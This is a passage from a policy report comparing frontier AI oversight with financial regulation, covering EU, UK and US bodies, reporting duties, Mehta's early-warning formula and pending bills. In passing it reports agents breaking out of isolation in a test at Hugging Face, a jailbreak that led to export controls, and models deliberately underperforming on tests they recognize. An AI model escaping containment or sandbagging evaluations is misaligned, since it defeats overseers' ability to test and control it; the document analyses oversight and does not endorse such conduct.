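However, the thrift office had sole charge and still did not examine AIG's swaps, and the Commission has conflicting priorities. Virkkunen is responsible for enforcing the AI Act and also wants to speed up the development of European models. The Commission also has to manage relations with Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke him again. The Commission argues over such priorities internally, so outsiders are even less likely to hear the arguments than when separate agencies disagree in a council.

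The AI Office also prefers persuasion. In its guidance, the European Commission calls compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue can fix a problem faster than a legal case, and a small staff can't litigate everything. But this approach depends on officials recognizing when dialogue has stopped working, and inaction bias tends to delay that sort of judgment.

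### A request is not an intervention

Officials learn from a request for information, but the request makes a model safer only if the company fixes something because it expects further action. The Commission had not intervened in either company's models by early December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. There was no public sign of an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

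It is too early to call this a failure under the four conditions set out at the start. Officials had evidence of a serious risk, and no other EU body was responsible for the developers. But it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission act on a test that went wrong, and the Commission had received the companies' replies less than two weeks earlier. That is a good reason to wait a little longer, but it will be a weaker one if the Commission asks for a third round of information and still reaches no decision.

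The Commission has at least used its power to demand information, unlike American financial regulators, who held themselves back by leaving theirs unused for years. If it opens proceedings, it can base them on answers that the companies were legally required to give.

### Britain's voluntary institute and its forum

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to control them. It is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory powers, so it can't compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. This makes it much more like CAISI, its American counterpart, than the AI Office.

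Under voluntary access, developers may speak more openly to researchers who can't fine them, and the institute can study a model before anyone has agreed on what the law should require. But the developer can stop sharing, which was also a weakness of METR's investigation of OpenAI. If the institute found a serious danger, it could warn ministers and the company, but somebody else would need the authority to act.

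The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the obvious candidate for that authority, has no power over companies or over its own members. The UK regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct set it up voluntarily to coordinate their work on digital services. No law makes it responsible for a shared risk, so it is closer to a working group than to a council.

The main problem is that the forum's members mostly regulate the companies that use AI, and stronger powers for the forum would not solve it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) found that British rules on online content, data protection and financial services are all aimed at users of the technology. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments, for example, has to identify and control the risks. But the developer knows more about how the model fails, and other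 companies may have adapted the model before the bank bought it. Reed and colleagues argue that no company in this chain sees the whole system, so regulators should extend the rules to developers and intermediaries while leaving the main responsibility with the user.

Better cooperation between the regulators of banks and online platforms therefore wouldn't give either regulator authority over how a developer tests its models. An escape like the one at Hugging Face could break British data protection or computer misuse law, but no member of the forum has the job of preventing it.

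### Critical third parties in finance

Britain can regulate some technology suppliers through the financial system. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in the services it provides to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK's financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then make rules for those services, demand information, investigate and give the company directions. Their rules took effect on January 1, 2025.

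This regime corrects one of the problems with FSOC's designation power, which covers only financial companies. The Treasury can designate a cloud provider or an AI developer, and it doesn't need a two-thirds vote to do so. But one body still decides whether to designate a company while others supervise it, a division that caused trouble in the United States. Regulators with rules ready to apply must therefore wait for a minister to designate a company.

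By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any providers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized this in a report that month on AI in financial services. It accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of taking a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial system depends on, and wanted regulators to run stress tests that simulate an AI-related shock to the market.

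A year without a designation does not prove inaction bias. The Treasury has to establish which companies are critical, and a bank may be able to switch AI models more easily than it can move its records to another cloud. The Treasury also had to consult the regulators and hear from the companies. But until it designates a company, the regulators can't use these powers to find out how well that company would cope with a failure.

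Even if an AI developer were designated quickly, the regime would cover only part of the risk from frontier AI, because it applies only to the services that a company provides to financial firms. Regulators could ask the developer how banks would keep working if its model went offline, or how it would warn them of a security flaw. They could not use the regime to supervise an experiment unrelated to those services, even if the experiment could lead to an attack on a hospital.

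### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Financial officials have begun to ask for controls earlier in a model's life. In 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reported that Bailey urged authorities to prioritize the safe release of advanced models and warned that many countries lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop, release and deploy them.

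Bailey was concerned that an AI-enabled attack on a widely used supplier could disrupt many banks at once and spread across borders. PYMNTS interpreted the letter as a call for authorities to ensure developers have adequate testing, security and release procedures before a powerful model becomes widely available. He also wanted financial firms to prepare for several institutions failing at the same time, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch after an attack.

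The FSB can't make anyone do this, because its decisions are not legally binding. It relies on its members to carry them out and on peer pressure when they don't. Some of the letter's requests also went to the wrong people. Finance ministers and central bankers can tell banks to prepare, as the European Central Bank did when it gave eurozone banks until October 31 to submit plans for dealing with the new models, but most of them have no authority over how a developer tests or releases a model. In the EU, the Commission has that authority.

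Bailey has the same difficulty in the UK, where he chairs the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The committee can recommend that the Treasury designate an AI developer as a critical third party, but the Treasury has no duty to follow the recommendation or to explain why it hasn't.

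## Which remedies from financial regulation would work for AI?

Financial regulators have tried several ways to make inaction harder, and some of them would suit frontier AI. Regular reports and thresholds written into law would need few changes, and American states have already adopted versions of both. Remedies that depend on an agreed measure of risk would be hard to apply, because there is no such measure for AI.

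### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check what the bank owns against what it owes. Pranav Mehta, who wants to adapt bank regulation to AI, admits in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that there is no equivalent way to check a model's capability. Officials can ask how much computing power a developer used, but they can't learn from that what the model can do or how it will behave.

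Bank supervisors can also watch what lenders charge a bank, which rises when lenders start to doubt it. Nobody reprices an AI developer's risk in this way. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, but a share price mostly reflects expected profits, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much harm the company does. An insurance premium would be more informative, but insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to cover, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Congress is also unlikely to settle developers' liability soon.

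Another difference is that financial risks usually build up over years, while Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to quarters. If officials studied a model for as long as FSOC studied MetLife, the developer would probably replace it before they finished.

When prevention fails in finance, a central bank can lend enough money to stop a panic, as the Federal Reserve did for AIG. But no institution could reverse the damage if a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes a similar point about insurance and compensation funds, which assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Waiting for proof of danger is therefore riskier in AI than in finance.

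Finally, AI regulators would oversee very few firms. The consultancy KPMG thinks only a few companies currently meet the thresholds in state AI laws. A short list is hard to defend politically, as FSOC found with its four designations. But it makes oversight cheaper, because one team of experts can get to know every firm.

These differences affect some remedies much more than others.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Verdict for AI |
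|---|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds | Council members avoid voting on a firm | Works for deciding who must report |
| Guided discretion | Officials put off decisions without explaining why | The duty to explain works now, but the indicator is missing |
| Act-or-explain | Agencies ignore recommendations | Works where an agency has the power to act |
| Backstop powers | The responsible authority does nothing | Works for modest penalties, risky for bans |
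| Agreed exits | Firms fight oversight instead of reducing risk | Works for models, not for whole companies |
| Standing reports | Officials rarely demand data | Fits AI best |
| Secure sharing | Agencies don't see one another's data | Easy to start, but limited on its own |
| Protected research office | Officials can't check what firms tell them | Essential, and hard to staff |

### Automatic thresholds in place of votes

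FSOC has to vote before it can put a non-bank firm under stricter rules. Bank holding companies come under stricter rules without a vote once their assets pass a threshold set by law. Congress set that threshold at $50 billion in 2010 and raised it to $250 billion for most purposes in 2018. It could set a similar threshold for non-banks, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the same amount of assets doesn't mean the same thing in every industry.

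A law that sets a threshold must also stop firms from reorganizing to escape it. A provision nicknamed "Hotel California" keeps large bank holding companies that took bailout money in the financial crisis under the stricter rules even if they change their legal form. They can appeal to FSOC, as Zions Bank did successfully in 2018. An AI law needs a similar provision because a developer could move its most advanced model into a new company with little revenue.

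Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. California and New York apply their strictest duties to companies that exceed both 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Companies above New York's thresholds, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register with the state by January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Officials did not have to vote on whether either company was dangerous, and neither company can complain that the state exempted its main competitor.

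A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time. Suppose developers of ordinary models double their training compute every six months. A company that uses a tenth of the threshold today would pass it in about 20 months, even if its models were far behind the frontier. Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let a dangerous model stay below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of setting criteria for each model. Finance and insurance regulators often focus on companies in this way because their products change quickly.

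Even a measure as stable as assets can miss dangerous firms. The three large banks that failed in spring 2023 each had less than $250 billion in assets. Companies also have an incentive to stay just below a fixed threshold.

A threshold works for AI if it determines which companies must report and open their models to testing, because a crude measure is good enough for that. It shouldn't be used to judge which models are safe. Legislators should base the threshold mainly on a company's size or spending, review it every year, and let officials add a smaller company when they have evidence about its models.

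### Guided discretion without a good indicator

Under guided discretion, officials must make a decision and explain it by reference to a published indicator, but they can depart from the indicator. Bank regulators use the credit gap this way when they set the countercyclical buffer. The method needs an indicator that everyone measures the same way, enough history to show which values came before a crisis, and a regular date for the decision.

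AI has no such indicator. Compute does not capture improvements in training, and models can reach the top score on a benchmark within a year or two. The number of reported incidents may rise only because companies are looking harder for them. The US government has not published its review framework, so outsiders have no standard to compare its decisions with.

In finance, countries' use of the buffer depended more on who had to take a position on it than on the credit gap, which suggests that the indicator may matter less than the duty to decide. A government could therefore begin with several imperfect indicators. Every three months, one named official could publish them, say whether current safeguards are adequate and give reasons. This could become a formality, like the yearly statements that FSOC's members sign. Requiring the official to say what would change the decision would make that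 less likely.

### Mehta's early-warning system

Mehta's framework is a detailed attempt to supply the missing indicator. It covers models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. It combines a pipeline for reports of danger with a set of measures that determine how strict a developer's safeguards must be.

The pipeline has four steps.

1. A "finder" submits a report in a standard format. Finders include the developer's own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators. They report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's behavior.
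2. A government coordinator ranks the report by severity and checks whether other developers have the same problem. A jailbreak that works against models from two companies, for example, would raise an alarm.
3. The coordinator sends the report to one of four working groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models.
4. The group carries out a plan it wrote in advance, such as isolating the model from the network, and takes extreme cases to the National Security Council.

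This assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong, which makes it harder for agencies to spread the blame for doing nothing. It also lets one body see weaknesses that developers share, such as dependence on the same cloud provider or testing software. For the United States, Mehta suggests that Commerce's export-control bureau receive the reports and CAISI evaluate them. Neither has the legal authority to require the reports, so he would start with a voluntary pilot.

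#### The formula

The main measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. Mehta calls it effective compute-at-risk:

**Score = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it has as much freedom to act as the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it affects as many users and other systems as the most widely used one. Mehta works through an example with invented numbers, in which about 400 employees use a research agent that can write to software other systems depend on.

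| Factor | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | **3.15 × 10²⁵** | **6.4 × 10²⁵** |

In the example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵. The best estimate falls below that threshold, but officials use the cautious estimate because the developer only partly disclosed what tools the agent can use. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose more, which would help a regulator that is reluctant to issue subpoenas.

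Two other measures determine whether the developer has done enough. The first counts hours of expert testing and discounts those by testers who lack independence or full access to the model. In the example, 1,680 hours count as only 588, below the required 1,000, mainly because the developer's own staff did most of the testing. The second measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62 against a required 0.75. The developer must therefore stop the agent from writing to the shared software until an independent audit, and can't give it more users or tools.

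The Hugging Face attack illustrates a weakness in the formula. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so their reach would have looked close to zero. With a reach of 0.01, even the cautious score in Mehta's example falls to about a twentieth of the strictest tier's threshold. He would set a minimum value for reach and recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. But if a model extends its reach by breaking out, officials may learn of it too late. They should score reach as if the isolation had failed, at least for models with strong hacking skills.

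#### The surge index

Mehta's capability surge index tracks how quickly the combined scores of the leading developers are rising. Two faster signals supplement it: progress on standard tests of AI agents, and any model that crosses a danger threshold announced in advance. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how strict the safeguards should be. Safeguards would tighten when progress speeds up and relax when it slows. A model that crossed a danger threshold could trigger tighter controls at once.

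The index could miss the kind of surge it is meant to detect. Suppose every developer's models became twice as autonomous while their compute and reach stayed the same. Their autonomy scores would not change, because Mehta measures each model against the most autonomous one, so the combined score would not change either. Officials would have to rely on the two supplementary signals. Measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would solve this problem.

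Relaxing safeguards when progress slows is also questionable. AI safeguards don't get used up the way banks' capital buffers do in a downturn, and a model that can attack computer networks is just as dangerous when its successor is delayed. Mehta's best argument for relaxing them is that rules may survive changes of government better if they are sometimes loosened as well as tightened.

#### Gaming, false assurance and abuse

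Mehta considers gaming the most important structural threat to his framework. Banks have long chosen favorable assumptions when they calculate how risky their assets are. Regulators responded with a floor, so that a bank's own calculation can't fall below 72.5 percent of the result from a standard method. Mehta would likewise give evaluators standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publish the developer's score beside the standard one, and let outside auditors check both. These measures would restrain developers, but he also cites evidence that some models deliberately perform worse on tests they recognize. Bank regulators have little experience with this problem, because a loan performs the same whether or not an examiner is looking at it.

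He also accepts that officials might trust the framework's scores too much, because its ratios and tiers look rigorous but rest on estimates built on other estimates. He proposes testing the measures in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model, and changing those that fail, though nobody has yet done this.

Recent events most strongly support the objection that the state could abuse the system. A coordinator with this much information could spy on developers, demand secret access to their models or punish companies that fall out of political favor. Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials use the reports, a board with outside members, court review, and an expiry date, so that the system continues only if legislators renew it. But the body he suggests should receive the reports is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic's models offline in June without a public explanation.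 A developer would think carefully before volunteering a report about a jailbreak to that department. CAISI is also part of Commerce, so the reports should go to a body outside the department, or the law should bar officials from using a voluntary report as grounds for an export order.

The pipeline is worth trying now because it needs only a standard form, a coordinator that developers trust, and working groups with clear duties. Governments should treat the formula as an experiment and publish its scores alongside other evidence until they know whether high scores predict trouble.

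### Act-or-explain

An act-or-explain duty works only if the agency has the power to act and would find a weak excuse embarrassing.

In Britain, the Treasury can ignore a recommendation to designate an AI developer as a critical third party. It would help if Parliament gave the Treasury the duty to respond that financial regulators already have, with a deadline of weeks rather than months.

The duty would achieve less in the United States. President Trump could order every agency to answer the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations in writing. But no agency can order a developer to improve its safeguards during a test, so each could truthfully reply that it has no authority to do so. Publishing these replies would at least show Congress which power is missing.

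### Backstop powers

A backstop power lets a second authority step in, as the European Central Bank can when national capital buffers are too low. The Federal Reserve has some emergency authority over payment and clearing systems that other agencies regulate, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it has never used that authority.

American states already provide a kind of backstop for AI. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). In New York, the state regulator decides which federal standards for incident reports qualify, and developers that use them must send the state a copy of each report (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A developer that chooses a federal standard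 and then breaks it also violates state law (legal text in IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), so New York could penalize a failure that federal officials had overlooked.

This backstop is vulnerable because the federal government opposes many state AI laws and may persuade a court or Congress to override them. It is also mild, since New York can penalize a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that the strictest duties cover, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Such a small penalty does little harm if the state makes a mistake, but it also gives a rich developer little reason to change its plans.

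A backstop that could take a model off the market would deter more, but each additional authority with that power makes it more likely that one will block a harmless model. A backstop would suit AI if the second authority could act only after the first had missed a deadline or refused in writing, except in an emergency.

### Agreed exits and "dynamic precaution"

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the ideal number of newly designated financial firms is zero. In *"Dynamic Precaution" in Maintaining Financial Stability* (2018), he argues that officials should keep monitoring the financial system as it changes and use the threat of designation to make firms reduce their risk. He compares this with merger review, in which companies and antitrust officials usually negotiate changes before the government goes to court.

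Gordon's main example is GE Capital. When FSOC designated the company, it had $539 billion in assets and lent to 57 million consumers. Its executives met FSOC's staff to discuss what the company could change, and by 2016 it no longer lent to American consumers or small businesses. The Federal Reserve wrote stricter standards for GE Capital but suspended most of them while the company restructured, so it was not paying to comply with rules that would soon stop applying to it. Gordon also credits the threat of designation with influencing other agencies. The SEC made mutual funds plan for sudden withdrawals after FSOC began studying the risks of asset managers.

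Agreed exits work only if the threat is credible, the firm can give up the risk, and there is a way to check that it has done so. FSOC's threat of designation has become less credible since it last designated a firm in 2014. For AI, a threshold set in law would provide a more reliable threat, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

A lender can become smaller and safer by selling its loans, but an AI developer's most dangerous asset is often its main product, and a developer that gives up its lead could regain it within months. It therefore makes little sense to release such a developer from oversight altogether. The developer can still reduce the risk from a particular model by limiting who uses it, removing some of its tools or fixing a jailbreak. Officials could lift restrictions on that model once tests show that the changes work.

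The Commerce Department improvised this kind of exit in June, when it ended its export controls in return for Anthropic's promises, without having told the company beforehand what would end them. The AI Act's binding commitments are a better version. Officials should add a new test after each major update, since a model can regain a dangerous ability much faster than a lender can rebuild a $539 billion business.

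Gordon also objects to making regulators calculate costs and benefits before they intervene. Unlike the chemistry of pollution, financial firms' behavior changes in response to a rule, which soon makes the estimate obsolete. AI developers adapt at least as quickly. If a law relies on early intervention, legislators should therefore specify whether officials have to weigh a company's costs. FSOC lost to MetLife in court on this question. Officials should still study a rule's likely effects, as Gordon accepts, even if they can't reduce them to one figure.

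### Standing reports

Standing reports make inaction bias less harmful, because officials keep receiving the information on schedule unless somebody decides to stop it. Without such reports, an official who wants data from one company has to decide to ask for it and then defend the request.

State AI laws already use one remedy from financial regulation, mandatory reporting to the government. In New York, large developers will have to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, the summaries are due every three months unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York developers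 must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Illinois will add independent audits in 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains why such reports suit a technology that changes quickly. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's law gives officials evidence for later decisions without requiring them to settle every rule now. This is a good answer to the problem of needing evidence to justify collecting more, provided that officials eventually use what they collect.

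The reports have an obvious weakness, because the developer chooses what goes into the summary. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state laws also don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the company must keep. A bank examiner can inspect the records behind a bank's figures, but an AI investigator may find that the developer has deleted the logs of what its agents did. Legislators should make developers preserve these logs for a fixed period and hand them over on request. ARI (2026), an American campaign group, wants federal minimum standards for developers' safety plans and independent checks on whether developers follow those plans. Without common standards, officials can't easily compare different companies' reports.

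The World Internet Conference's November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, state laws may help shape a federal one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international approaches both call for published safety plans, and that their main elements are influencing ideas for a federal bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might win enough votes in both parties to override a presidential veto, which would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

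Standing reports are the remedy that fits AI best. They don't require agencies to agree on a measure of risk or vote on whether a company is dangerous, and officials can change the questions as models change.

### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Agencies can't act on reports they never see. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He is especially concerned about models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards against hacking for the test.

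New York is well placed to do this because its AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department can forward incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A state without its own AI law could therefore receive information it has no power to demand.

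State financial regulators have several shared systems. They used to contact one another case by case, as CSBS's *Networked Supervision* describes, but can now send information securely to all the relevant regulators at once. The State Examination System looks best suited to AI reports, and it also lets several states examine a company together (CSBS's *State Examination System*). State of Maine's *State Examination System (SES)* describes it as a secure online platform for examinations, investigations and enforcement. A system like this would avoid the need for some of the separate agreements that slowed the OFR's work with other agencies.

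Financial regulators built these systems for state-licensed companies, however, and most of their users are financial examiners. Other states would have to choose officials who understand AI and give them access. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is not a financial regulator, so the state with the most relevant experience might be missing from them at first. A collection of reports on the weaknesses of frontier models would also attract hackers. Developers may write less candidly if they expect dozens of states to read their reports, especially since a state attorney general could use them in a lawsuit.

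New York's office also has discretion over whether to share a report, so an official who is unsure can keep it. The office could adopt a rule that it shares each report within a set number of days unless it records a reason not to. It should also remove technical details that would help an attacker. From 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly summary with companies' names removed. There are so few large developers, however, that readers may be able to guess which company each incident involved.

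Narayan's proposal is worth adopting because it is quick and cheap. It would let several states notice the same danger but would not give any of them the power to stop it.

### A research office that can check the answers

Officials need experts of their own to judge whether a developer's reports are accurate. The OFR was supposed to do this for finance, but its independent funding did not protect it from staff cuts, because the president can remove its director, who sets the budget in consultation with the Treasury Secretary. Congress could also cut that funding, which comes from fees on large banks. The Congressional Research Service reported that the House's 2025 budget bill would have limited those fees to about $16 million a year, when the OFR and FSOC together expected to spend $136 million.

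An AI research office needs a guaranteed minimum budget as well as a protected source of money. It must also compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* recommends an oversight body run by the industry, partly because it could pay market wages. A public office could pay similar wages if legislators exempted it from normal government pay limits, as Congress has done for several financial regulators. The office would also need enough computing power to run large tests, and a legal right to examine models before their release and while developers use them internally.

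This is affordable because there are few developers. Pour Demain recommended a staff of 160 for the EU, which would be only about 16 people for each of the ten or so companies that received the Commission's safety questions.

New York has started a smaller version at Binghamton University. The new center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety plans, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. The OFR spent more than twice that amount in 2024, so the center will need regular funding, as well as rules to prevent donors from influencing its findings. It has one advantage over the OFR, which is that a president can't dismiss its director because it is at a state university.

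## Would a single regulator or a supervised industry body do better than a council?

A single regulator would probably act sooner than a council, but it would still need other agencies' secret information and expertise. An industry body could afford better engineers than either, though only a capable public supervisor could stop its members from writing rules that favor themselves. American politicians and AI executives proposed both designs in 2026, and some bills proposed putting one existing department in charge. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

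### Repairing the council

Saguato blames much of FSOC's uneven record on its leadership. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, so its activity rises and falls with elections, a pattern he calls "political cyclicality". FSOC was fully engaged in its first two years, shrank during the first Trump administration and revived under Treasury Secretary Yellen. Over the same decade, some critics accused it of overreach and others of doing too little.

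He proposes small changes that draw on British and EU experience. Congress could make the chair of the Federal Reserve a co-chair of FSOC or set up a new systemic risk council inside the Federal Reserve. Either change would give more of the work to officials whose terms don't end when a president leaves.

The effect of adding a co-chair would depend on the voting rule. Suppose the Treasury Secretary has a 40 percent chance of favoring a worthwhile measure, the Federal Reserve's chair has a 70 percent chance, and they decide independently. If a measure needs both of them, its chance of getting their support is 28 percent, lower than the 40 percent with the Secretary alone. If either can bring it to a vote, its chance of reaching one is 82 percent. Adding a co-chair would therefore work best if Congress also ended the Secretary's veto over designations.

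Saguato considers the possibility that Congress wanted FSOC's policy to change with elections. On that view, a less active council under a president who dislikes regulation is doing what voters asked. But a risk that takes a decade to build up will outlast several such changes.

The repair is hard to copy for AI because no AI agency has the Federal Reserve's income, staff and long history of independence. Congress could establish the Super Intelligence Force in law and give it an act-or-explain power, but the force would still have no experts of its own.

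### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court considered the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. The law let the president remove a commissioner only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that after the ruling, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another.

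The ruling weakens the case for a council too. FSOC appealed partly because its members did not all answer to the same person, so one member might resist another's mistake. If the president can dismiss any of them, they will tend to vote the same way. Saguato's proposal also assumes that the Federal Reserve's chair is harder to dismiss than a Treasury Secretary. In May 2025 the Court had signaled in another case that it regarded the Federal Reserve as different from other agencies, but a new AI regulator would be unlikely to get the same treatment.

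The advantage of political control is that voters know whom to blame. But it also means an AI regulator could become stricter or more lenient every four years, however carefully Congress designs the agency.

### One department in charge

Several members of Congress would give the lead to an existing department, but they disagree about which one.

- Energy: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
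- Homeland Security: the AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order emergency action against a dangerous system after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
- The National Security Agency: an earlier bill by Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the government access to frontier models. The agency's director could then offer guidance but not block a release, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains.
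- Commerce: the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an Under Secretary for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. The new under secretary would receive incident reports and license private organizations to assess developers. Three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, would each have a 180-day deadline, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A legal deadline helps counter inaction bias because an official who misses it has visibly failed. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would also give a role to Commerce, whose standards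 agency, NIST, would write safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

A lead agency can start quickly because it already has staff, offices and a budget. But it tends to see every risk in terms of its own mission. Thomas expects the Energy Department to look at AI through "an energy lens". The NSA would presumably notice a model that can break into networks sooner than one that gives patients dangerous advice. An agency's existing powers can also narrow its view. When Commerce wanted to stop a jailbreak in June, the law available to it covered exports, so it barred foreigners from using the model, even though the flaw had nothing to do with nationality.

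Senate negotiators also favored Commerce. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Developers could challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters reporting in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

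### A new regulator

A bill from Warner and his fellow Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim would establish an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release (Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). It appears to be the measure that PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The senators tried to force a vote around the end of September, but a Republican objection stopped them, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

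The board would be another council if agency delegates filled its seats, and a regulator if its members worked full time and could stop a release. Even as a regulator, it would sit inside a department whose Secretary can act on his own under export law.

Others want a more powerful body from the start. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that from its first day could block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen.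 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

A single regulator can act quickly once it has its powers, as the AI Office did with its first requests, but creating one takes longer than that. Thomas thinks a new independent agency would be the hardest design to get through Congress and could take years to set up, which is a long time for a technology whose leading models change every few months.

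The more serious objection is that a single regulator can fail with nobody in a position to correct it, as the thrift office did with AIG. A regulator that deals with only a handful of companies may also come to share their view of the risk, because its staff will spend their days with those companies' engineers and may hope to work there later.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organization, a term that understates the government's role. Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, and its rules bind them with the force of law. FINRA drafts the rules, but the SEC has to approve them and can amend or cancel them. FINRA also examines its members and punishes violations. A firm can appeal a penalty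 to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's members fund it, but its board has 12 public governors and ten from the industry to keep the members from controlling it. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

A supervised industry body is attractive for overseeing AI because it could pay more and move faster than a government agency. Thomas puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million. A hundred of them would cost about $100 million a year, nearly three-quarters of what FSOC and the OFR together expected to spend in 2025. An industry body could pay this without asking Congress to exempt its staff from civil service pay limits, and it could draft rules with help from people who build the models.

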